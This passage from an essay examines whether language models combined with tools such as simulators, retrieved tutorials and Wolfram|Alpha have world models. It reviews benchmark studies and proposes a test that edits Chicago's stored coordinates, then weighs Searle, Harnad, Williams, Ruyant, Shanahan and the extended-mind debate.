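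*ToolLibGen* (2025) also reports that tools improved answers only when they contained useful knowledge or methods for the problem, and that the ability to run code didn't always beat ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

### Offering agents a simulator

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, directly tested how models use a transition model. They let nine models that accept images try out actions in a simulator before taking them. The simulator only predicts what an action would do. Unlike a curated knowledge base, it stores no checked facts about cities or people.

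The models had to cross a frozen lake without falling in, find their way around a building, control a robot arm, and solve Sokoban puzzles, in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. For these tasks, the simulator was a copy of the environment, so its predictions were accurate and poor performance could not be due to simulator errors.

The table gives results for five of the nine models, averaged over the four tasks.

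| Model | Attempts with at least one call | Success without the simulator | Success with it available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Almost 100% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |

Two of the nine models improved slightly on average, six got worse and one stayed the same. Some gains on individual tasks were larger. GPT-5's success rate rose from 77 to 89 per cent on the frozen lake and from 6 to 14 per cent on Sokoban.

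The simulator helped mainly by improving a model's plan or its grasp of the current situation. When the simulator hurt, models often repeated the same actions or kept revising their plans without making progress. These causes are tentative because GPT-4o helped assign them. Models that called the simulator more often in a task were also less likely to succeed, but they may have done so because the task was hard.

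Qian and colleagues also forced the models to simulate every action before taking it. Average success fell on all four tasks, and by more than when the simulator was optional. Some of this drop may come from the step limit, because their published procedure counts a simulated action towards the same limit as a real one. An agent that has ten steps and simulates every move first can make only five real moves, so it would fail any puzzle that needs six, however well it used the predictions.

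A separate test used questions about pictures, with a video-generating program as the simulator. GPT-5 never called it, and no model's average accuracy changed by more than about a percentage point. In this test the simulator could be wrong, and vague requests often produced confusing videos.

All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at deciding when to simulate. The result still shows that adding an accurate transition model to a system doesn't guarantee better decisions.

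### Predictions based on retrieved instructions

A language model can also make the predictions itself, guided by retrieved text. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach for computer tasks, such as inserting a screenshot into a document. The software first retrieves tutorials for the relevant program. The language model then proposes one or more actions, predicts the next few steps after each, and ranks the results. The software carries out the highest-ranked action.

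The researchers first tested what three language models could predict without this help. Given two possible next screens, the models chose the right one 77 to 86 per cent of the time. They did worse at planning whole tasks, with only 50 to 65 per cent of their plans matching the correct procedure. When they could read retrieved tutorials, 85 to 95 per cent matched. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the three models, judged all the plans, including its own, by comparing them with tutorials, so a model that had just read a tutorial had an obvious advantage.

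Success at the tasks themselves is better evidence. These are the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 87 desktop tasks and 113 web tasks:

| Method | Desktop tasks | Web tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Neither tutorials nor simulation | 28.5% | 28.9% |
| Tutorials only | 27.8% | 32.8% |
| Simulation only | 31.2% | 31.9% |
| Tutorials and simulation | 38.5% | 34.6% |

On the desktop tasks, tutorials helped only when the model also used them to simulate what would happen, but on the web tasks, tutorials alone gave most of the benefit. The simulation-only method was an earlier system that also simulated and scored the steps differently, so the tutorials may not explain the whole difference between the last two rows.

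Without the tutorials, success stopped improving after about two imagined steps, because errors in one prediction carried over into the next. The tutorials also raised that limit to about three steps.

Mei and colleagues got better results from simulation than Qian and colleagues did, even though Mei's predictions were less accurate. One likely reason is that Mei's software controlled how the model used its predictions. The software prompted the model for a ranking and then acted on it, so the model couldn't keep simulating indefinitely. Simulated steps also didn't count toward the limit on real steps.

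The curated part of this system is its collection of tutorials. When a program's menus change, people can replace the tutorial, and the model's predictions should then change too. But the tutorials don't compute anything, so the predictions still depend on the language model's weights.

### Changing a stored fact

A higher score doesn't show that a particular answer depends on a particular record. Researchers can test this by changing the record. Suppose they make a private copy of a knowledge base and move Chicago 15° west, from 87.63° to 102.63° west. The distance formula then gives these answers:

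| Question | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| How far is San Francisco from Chicago? | 1,855 miles | 1,085 miles |
| How far is New York from Chicago? | 711 miles | 1,481 miles |
| Which of the two is nearer to Chicago? | New York | San Francisco |
| How far is San Francisco from New York? | 2,566 miles | 2,566 miles |

Before the stored coordinates are changed, a correct answer reveals little about its source, because a language model may have learned from text that New York is 711 miles from Chicago. After the change, the coordinates and the training text lead to different answers.

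A combined system that uses the stored coordinates throughout will give all four answers in the last column, while one that ignores them will give the old answers. A system might also use them only in part. For example, it might call the tool for the first question and report 1,085 miles, then answer the third from its weights and say that New York is nearer. It would then have used one result from the knowledge base but not the map as a whole. The last question checks that the change hasn't affected answers that should stay the same.

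The knowledge system itself passes the test easily, but the language model may not keep consulting it, and its calls to the system can vary from one run to the next. Researchers would therefore have to ask each question many times, in several wordings, and report how often all the answers are consistent with one another.

If a combined system passed, its answers about these cities would depend on a lasting record that people can correct, and correcting a fact in that record would also change the other answers that depend on it. A standalone language model can't reliably provide this. Passing wouldn't show that the language model had learned any geography, or that the system would consult its tool about other subjects.

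### When the tool and the weights disagree

Tools and language models also give different answers when no one has edited a fact. In *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2026) asked seven models the same questions twice, once telling them to use only what they had learned in training and once telling them to use only tools. The questions came from standard tests, mostly of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

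The table shows how often the two answers differed for four of the models, and how often only one was right. The last two columns also count the questions on which both answers were right, to give the score each model would get by always choosing the same source.

| Model | Answers differ | Only the tool answer is right | Only the memory answer is right | Score from always using the tool | Score from always using memory |
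|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.1% | 7.2% | 2.7% | 81.4% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 9.1% | 3.0% | 81.3% | 75.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 26.9% | 8.3% | 11.6% | 70.6% | 73.9% |
| Groq Llama 3 8B | 83.2% | 1.2% | 38.1% | 11.9% | 48.8% |

GPT-4o would do better if it relied on its tools, and the small Llama model would do far worse. The "tool" answers include any mistakes a model made in choosing a tool, writing the request or reading the result. The small model's poor score is therefore probably due more to how it used its tools than to the tools themselves.

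Cheng and colleagues then showed the models both answers and asked them to choose. They define memory bias as the chance that a model keeps its own answer when only the tool is right, and tool bias as the chance that it accepts the tool's answer when only its own is right. For GPT-4o, both were about 42 per cent. On those figures, it would have got more of the disputed questions right by always choosing the tool. But Cheng and colleagues also describe the figures as shares of all answers, so it is unclear exactly what they measure.

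Samsami, Richter and colleagues (2024), in *Too Big to Fool*, deliberately created disagreements by adding false hints to multiple-choice questions. In a question about why magnets stick to a refrigerator door, the right answer was that the door contains iron, but the hint gave its smoothness as the reason. They tested a smaller and a larger model from each of four families. Every model's accuracy fell, but within each family the larger model lost a smaller share of its accuracy.

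When the hint was true, all the models got nearly every question right, so the larger models weren't simply ignoring the hints. The researchers conclude that larger models are better at checking new information against what they have learned. But a hint that names the right option is much easier to use than the output of most tools, and the models in this study are now old.

Both studies tested only the direct answer. They didn't test whether a model that used a new fact in that answer also answered related questions consistently with it. If the language model answers a later question without calling the tool again, a fact the tool supplied earlier might leave related answers unchanged, as the edit about Sundar Pichai and Apple did.

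### When a system should not trust its tool

These results complicate the test with Chicago, because the new coordinates are false and a good system might reasonably reject them. If it replied that the database seemed to have Chicago in the wrong place, it would fail the test while giving the user better information. A system that repeated every number from its tool would pass, but it would also repeat the tool's errors, such as the claim that the Hundred Years' War began in 1159.

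How far a language model should defer to its tool depends on which of the two is more likely to be right. The tool is usually more reliable for a share price or a long calculation. But an odd result for a famous date may mean that the tool has matched the name to the wrong record, and the model needs some knowledge of its own to notice the mistake. Davis and Aaronson found that GPT-4 could sometimes, but not reliably, tell that a plug-in's answer made no physical sense, and that it could rarely work out what had gone wrong.

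Researchers can test the two abilities separately by using invented towns. No training text contains these towns' coordinates, so nothing the language model learned in training conflicts with the tool's output. If the system's answers don't change when the stored coordinates do, it is failing to use the stored facts. A second test could put false coordinates for real cities into the knowledge base and count how often the system warns the user.

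## Whether the model belongs to the system

Even if a language model based every answer about Chicago on Wolfram|Alpha's stored coordinates, a critic might still deny that the combined system has a world model. The critic might argue that the coordinates are about Chicago only for the people who write and read them. Or the critic could accept that they are about Chicago but argue that they belong to Wolfram|Alpha, so a language model that looks them up has no more of a world model than before. Better test scores can't answer either objection, because neither depends on how many questions the system gets right.

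### Meaning borrowed from people

A red traffic light means "stop" because people treat it that way. If everyone agreed to use blue instead, red would no longer mean "stop". Philosophers call meaning that depends on people's use or interpretation "derived content". A driver's belief that the light is red seems different, because it is about the light whether or not anyone interprets it.

The objection to knowledge systems is:

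1. The symbols in a knowledge base have only derived content.
2. A system has a world model only if its representations are about the world without anyone having to interpret them.

Therefore a knowledge system has no world model.

The best-known argument that a program's symbols have only derived content comes from the philosopher John Searle. His paper *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) discusses a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. The story leaves out whether he ate it, but the program could answer that he didn't, because its builders had given it a representation of what people know about restaurants. Like Cyc, it relied on everyday knowledge that people had written down.

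Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a locked room and doing the program's job himself. People outside hand him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and handing others back. They call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call what he returns answers. If the rules are good enough, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't know that the story is about a hamburger. The encyclopedia article *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes a 1999 version in which he describes the boxes of Chinese symbols in the room as a database.

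Searle concludes that running a program can't by itself produce understanding. The program has rules for handling symbols, but any meaning the symbols seem to have is "solely in the minds" of the people who program and use the computer. He says the argument also applies to SHRDLU. If so, it applies to Wolfram|Alpha too, because the man in the Chinese room wouldn't understand the symbols in its record for Tokyo either.

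Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how a program's symbols could have meanings of their own instead of meanings "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. A knowledge base can be circular in the same way. Its record for Tokyo gives Japan as the country, and its record for Japan gives Tokyo as the capital. Harnad proposed building up from the senses, with category names based on representations of what things look or sound like. His design has no separate module of symbols, such as a knowledge base.

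Some of Wolfram|Alpha's records change with the world, because it takes in live feeds such as weather data. Searle would not accept that this solves the problem. In reply to critics who wanted to put the computer inside a robot, he imagines that some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the robot's television camera and that some of those he hands back move its arms. He would still see only squiggles and would not know that the robot exists.

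### An encyclopedia without a reader

In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) had much higher hopes for written knowledge. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, had helped build Dendral, a program that works out the structure of chemical compounds. For one compound, the basic geometry allowed about 43 million structures, and adding chemists' knowledge step by step cut this to one. He and Lenat concluded that a program performs a complex task well mainly because of the knowledge it contains about its subject.

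But programs like Dendral covered only one subject. A program for diagnosing skin diseases might diagnose measles in an old car with reddish spots. Lenat and Feigenbaum relied on Cyc's staff to supply the missing common sense by entering what encyclopedia writers had left unsaid. They treated perception, movement and emotion in much the same way. Cyc would not see or feel anything, but it would have descriptions detailed enough to reason about people who do.

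The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith replied in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991). As the title suggests, he thought the project was more likely to produce an electronic encyclopedia than an intelligent system. He argued that a system needs to take part in the world its symbols are about. An encyclopedia contains many truths, but a reader has to connect them to the things they describe. Adding everything the reader already knows to the encyclopedia would not make that connection.

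Lenat and Feigenbaum's own account of language gives Smith some support. They point out that even a newspaper report about a court ruling is full of metaphors, such as a company "pushed" to the "brink", and that these metaphors are eventually based on bodily notions such as up, cold and pain. People know these notions from having bodies, but Cyc has only more symbols for them.

This is a serious objection to the hope that Cyc would become intelligent, but a much weaker objection to the claim that Cyc contains a model of some parts of the world. Better rules could stop a program from diagnosing a car with measles, even if the program never understood what a car was.

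### Maps, stars and curators

The objection's main weakness is its second premise, that a world model must be about the world without anyone's interpretation. A paper map of Lisbon and an orrery have only derived content, but both are models. Physics engines, which Yildirim and Paul use as examples of world models, would also fail this requirement if Searle is right. A critic may still insist on this requirement, but then "world model" means something much closer to a mind, which Marcus's definition does not require. Searle himself accepts computers as tools for studying the mind, but rejects the claim that the right program would literally understand.

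Some philosophers also reject the first premise, that the symbols have only derived content. They hold that a system's internal states can represent something because of how the states are arranged and how the system uses them.

The arrangement of a set of numbers isn't enough to determine what they represent. For example, the coordinates of Chicago and Tokyo put the two cities 91.2° apart, as measured from the centre of the Earth. Astronomers also describe a star's position in the sky with two angles, and the same formula gives the angle between two stars. Two stars with the same coordinates as Chicago and Tokyo would therefore be 91.2° apart in the sky, and a list of coordinates for 100 cities could equally be a list for 100 stars.

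Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, adds two conditions, which he takes mainly from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. The system's processing has to depend on the relations between its internal states. The system must also do its task better the more closely those relations match the thing represented. For example, according to some theories, a rat's brain uses the connections between its place cells to find the shortest route to a goal. If those connections matched the layout of the maze badly, the rat would take worse routes.

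Williams applies these conditions to language models, but they fit Wolfram|Alpha's city records well. The distance formula uses the relation between two sets of coordinates, and the answers get worse as the coordinates get less accurate. Moving Chicago's coordinates 15° west made its calculated distance from San Francisco wrong by 770 miles.

"Better" and "worse" assume that the program's task is to give distances between cities rather than angles between stars. Williams thinks a system's task depends on its history, in particular on what led it to keep behaving as it does. A frog snaps at small dark flying things because, in the past, they were usually food, so it has failed if it catches something else. Wolfram|Alpha's curators keep or correct a coordinate based on where the city is, not where any star is, so on Williams's account the program's task concerns cities.

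A follower of Searle would reply that the curators are the ones who know about Chicago, so the content is still derived. Most of the records did come from what the curators knew. But if everyone who could read the labels died overnight and the weather instruments kept sending data, the temperature recorded for Chicago would still rise and fall with the temperature there. The record would still represent the weather on a view like Williams's, but would be only electricity in a machine on Searle's. We couldn't settle this by observation, because both views are compatible with everything the machine does.

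### The same objection to language models

Searle's argument applies to any program, including one that simulates every firing neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, so it applies to neural networks too. The man in the room could do the calculations for ChatGPT's 175 billion weights by hand, although at one multiplication a second he would need about 5,500 years for each token.

Williams retells a version by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller that is aimed at language models. Two English speakers on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually starts answering in place of one of the speakers. It may reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it has never come across a coconut and can't connect the word to one. A model trained only on text is in the same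 position.

So the objection can't show that language models do better than knowledge systems. If derived content rules out a world model, the words a language model writes can't count as one any more than Wolfram|Alpha's records can, because both get their meaning from people.

Researchers used a probe to find a direction in Llama 2's activations that corresponds to latitude, but nobody chose that direction to stand for latitude, as a curator chose a certain number to be Chicago's latitude. If such a direction represents anything, it does so because of its structure and use, which makes it a better candidate for having content of its own than a curated record is.

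Williams thinks this is possible but unproven. He describes an experiment in which researchers extracted the change in a model's activations when it goes from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added that change while the model was processing "China", it moved towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, but where it worked, the model's output depended on a relation between its internal states.

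That relation might hold between words rather than places. To separate the two, Williams supposes that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still names Warsaw as the capital would then be wrong about Poland, though its answer would match what people write. For Williams, whether that answer counts as a failure depends on how the model was trained. Next-token prediction rewards probable text, whether or not it is true. Further training on people's ratings can reward an answer *because* it is true, so a model trained this way may have the task of getting Poland right. The raters link the model to the world as the curators do for Wolfram|Alpha, so accepting one link and rejecting the other would be inconsistent.

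Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, reaches a more sceptical conclusion by treating a language model as a tool like a map or a scientific model. He compares three accounts, on which such a tool represents whatever it resembles, whatever its users intend, or whatever the norms for its use specify. He prefers the third because it allows for misuse. Someone who uses a map of Lisbon to get around Brussels is misusing it, and intending it to represent Brussels doesn't make it a map of Brussels.

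On this account, a language model represents a class of texts that its makers consider appropriate. Ruyant points out that developers train it on texts and call it a model of language, and that its tokens are often fragments with no meaning. Some models split "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired", and "ired" doesn't stand for anything in the world. A conversation with a chatbot is then a kind of fiction, and a user who takes its output as a direct description of the world makes the same mistake as the tourist in Brussels.

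Norms can change, however. Ruyant allows that both makers and established practice can set them, and companies now sell language models for answering factual questions. He thinks this encourages misuse, but if enough people use a tool for a purpose its makers designed it for, it becomes hard to say what its proper use is. Ruyant's question also differs from Williams's. He asks what a language model represents for its users, whereas Williams asks what its internal states represent in the network's own processing. A network could contain a map of cities that no user consults directly.

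Ruyant doesn't discuss Wolfram|Alpha, but on his account it clearly represents the world in the same way as the map represents Lisbon. This kind of representation requires only derived content, and Wolfram|Alpha qualifies because its makers offer it as a source of facts about the world and people use it as one.

### Who has the map

Suppose, then, that Wolfram|Alpha has a map of cities. The second objection is that a language model doesn't acquire the map by calling it:

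1. The map is in Wolfram|Alpha.
2. The language model only sends text to Wolfram|Alpha and receives text back.
3. Exchanging text with something doesn't give the language model what that thing contains.

Therefore the language model still has no map.

This is a good argument, but its conclusion is about the language model, while premise 4 of the original argument is about the whole system. Under that premise, a system has any world model that its parts hold and that the system uses.

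People easily confuse a bare model with the system built around it because they call both a "language model". Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, separates them. The bare model is the network's design and its trained weights. To make it answer a question about which country lies south of Rwanda, engineers put the question into a script of a conversation with a knowledgeable AI agent, and other software manages the turns. Even a chatbot without tools therefore includes more than the bare model.

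Shanahan then imagines a system that regularly consults Wikipedia and edits the language model's weights to keep its predictions accurate. He finds it more tempting to credit this system with beliefs, but only as a whole, because the language model in it is still predicting sequences. He is still cautious, because people learn to talk about what is true by living in a world they share with other speakers. But he accepts that an encyclopedia contains knowledge, although it believes nothing. Having a world model, in Marcus's sense, is closer to containing knowledge than to believing something.

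Searle's critics made a similar distinction in 1980. They granted that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese. But they said he is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that this system does understand. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

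This does little to show that the system has no world model, whatever it shows about understanding. Suppose the material the man memorises includes the coordinates of 100 cities, written in Chinese, and the rules for computing distances. He can now give the right distance from Chicago to Tokyo when someone asks in Chinese. If he memorises a corrected position for Chicago, his answers about its distance from the other 99 cities all change to match, so he has a usable map in his head even though he doesn't know it is a map.

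But when asked the same question in English, he doesn't know the answer. Memorizing the map didn't connect it to the rest of what he knows. A combined system can have the same problem when it reports a distance from its tool and then answers a related question from its weights. How well the parts work together matters more than whether one is physically inside another.

### Otto's notebook

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers described a case with better connections in *The Extended Mind* (1998). Inga wants to go to the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers it is on 53rd Street, and sets off. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and sets off too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before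 he looked it up, because his notebook does for him what memory does for her.

They didn't think that everything people look up is part of their minds. Otto's notebook has four features that set it apart:

- He always has it with him and rarely acts on such matters without consulting it.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He accepts what he finds there automatically.
- He accepted the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

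They were less sure that the last is necessary. All four are conditions for *belief*, so they require more than premise 4 does, but they are a useful test of how closely a language model and Wolfram|Alpha work together.

Whether ChatGPT constantly uses Wolfram|Alpha depends on the software. ChatGPT sometimes answered without calling Wolfram|Alpha until the user told it to, whereas Otto would rarely leave for a museum without checking his notebook. Developers could fix this by having the software send every question about distances to Wolfram|Alpha.

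Access is easier for some questions than others. Finding the distance between two large cities takes one short call. But GPT-4 made 40 calls to find when the Hundred Years' War began and stopped without an answer, so its access in that case was more like Otto's would be if he had to search someone else's barely legible notebook.

Language models also meet the condition of automatic acceptance only some of the time, since they sometimes give their own answer instead of the tool's. This may be an advantage, because Otto would repeat any mistake in his notebook. The condition tests how much a system relies on a source, but the value of that reliance depends on how good the source is.

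Wolfram|Alpha fails the condition about past acceptance because its curators checked the entries and the language model played no part. Notes that an agent writes for itself during a long task, and that the surrounding software keeps for later, fit this condition much better, though they are also more likely to be wrong. These notes therefore resemble Otto's notebook more closely than Wolfram|Alpha does, which is a problem for using Clark and Chalmers to argue that a language model gets its world model from Wolfram|Alpha.

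Suppose a woman keeps an almanac on her shelf and consults it a few times a year. She looks up the population of Togo, an entry she has never read, and believes what it says. Few people would say that she knew the population before she looked it up, though most would say that she could find it out. A language model that occasionally calls Wolfram|Alpha seems to be in the same position.

The woman is a complete person without the almanac, and it would be odd to treat her and the book as a single thing. The comparison is misleading in this respect, because a language model's weights are only one part of a product that a company assembles from weights, prompts, software and often tools. There is no obvious reason to treat the weights alone as the system. A library is a better comparison. It has a map of Togo if the staff can find one on its shelves, even if no librarian has ever looked at it.

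### Connections and parts

In *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001), Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reject Clark and Chalmers's view. They argue that a connection between a mind and an object, however close, doesn't make the object part of the mind, and they later called the assumption that it does the coupling-constitution fallacy. For example, a radio depends on a transmitter for everything it plays, but the transmitter isn't part of the radio. They also hold that mental states must have underived content, which the writing in Otto's notebook lacks.

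Their point about content raises the objection to knowledge bases again, and the same reply applies. The point may show that a combined system doesn't *believe* what is in Wolfram|Alpha, but a model, like a map, can have derived content.

Their point about connections would defeat an argument that Wolfram|Alpha is part of the system *because* the language model calls it. Premise 4 instead starts with a system that already includes the tool. Counting the tool as a part still has to be justified, and defining the system to include it isn't enough. Anyone can define a system made up of ChatGPT and every book in the Library of Congress. That system would contain all the maps in the library, but the definition wouldn't improve any answers.

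The program that the language model writes is clearly part of WorldCoder, because the planner can't plan without it. A website that a chatbot happens to read once is clearly not part of the chatbot. Wolfram|Alpha falls between these cases. Another company runs it, many products share it, and ChatGPT kept working after OpenAI withdrew the plugins. But two flats that share a boiler both have heating until someone turns it off, and Wolfram|Alpha could likewise have been part of ChatGPT until the plugins were withdrawn.

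Where a piece of knowledge is still matters to whoever has to fix a mistake, although Lenat and Feigenbaum predicted in 1987 that people and computers would work together so smoothly that it would hardly matter. If a language model that queries Wolfram|Alpha dates the Hundred Years' War to 1159, a curator may need to correct a record, or a developer may need to change how the model words its requests. They can find out which without deciding whether Wolfram|Alpha counts as part of the system.

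Premise 4 is therefore true in a modest sense. If the tool is a working part of a system, and the system's answers on a subject depend on the tool's model, then the system has a model of that subject. The language model inside it gains nothing lasting, because the call doesn't change its weights. The premise also doesn't extend to understanding or belief, because a whole doesn't automatically understand or believe what its parts do. For example, one member of a committee may understand a contract that the committee as a body does not.

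It also applies only to subjects on which the system relies on its tool. A product that sends questions about distances to Wolfram|Alpha and answers questions about books from its weights has a map of cities but may lack a dependable record of who wrote which book.
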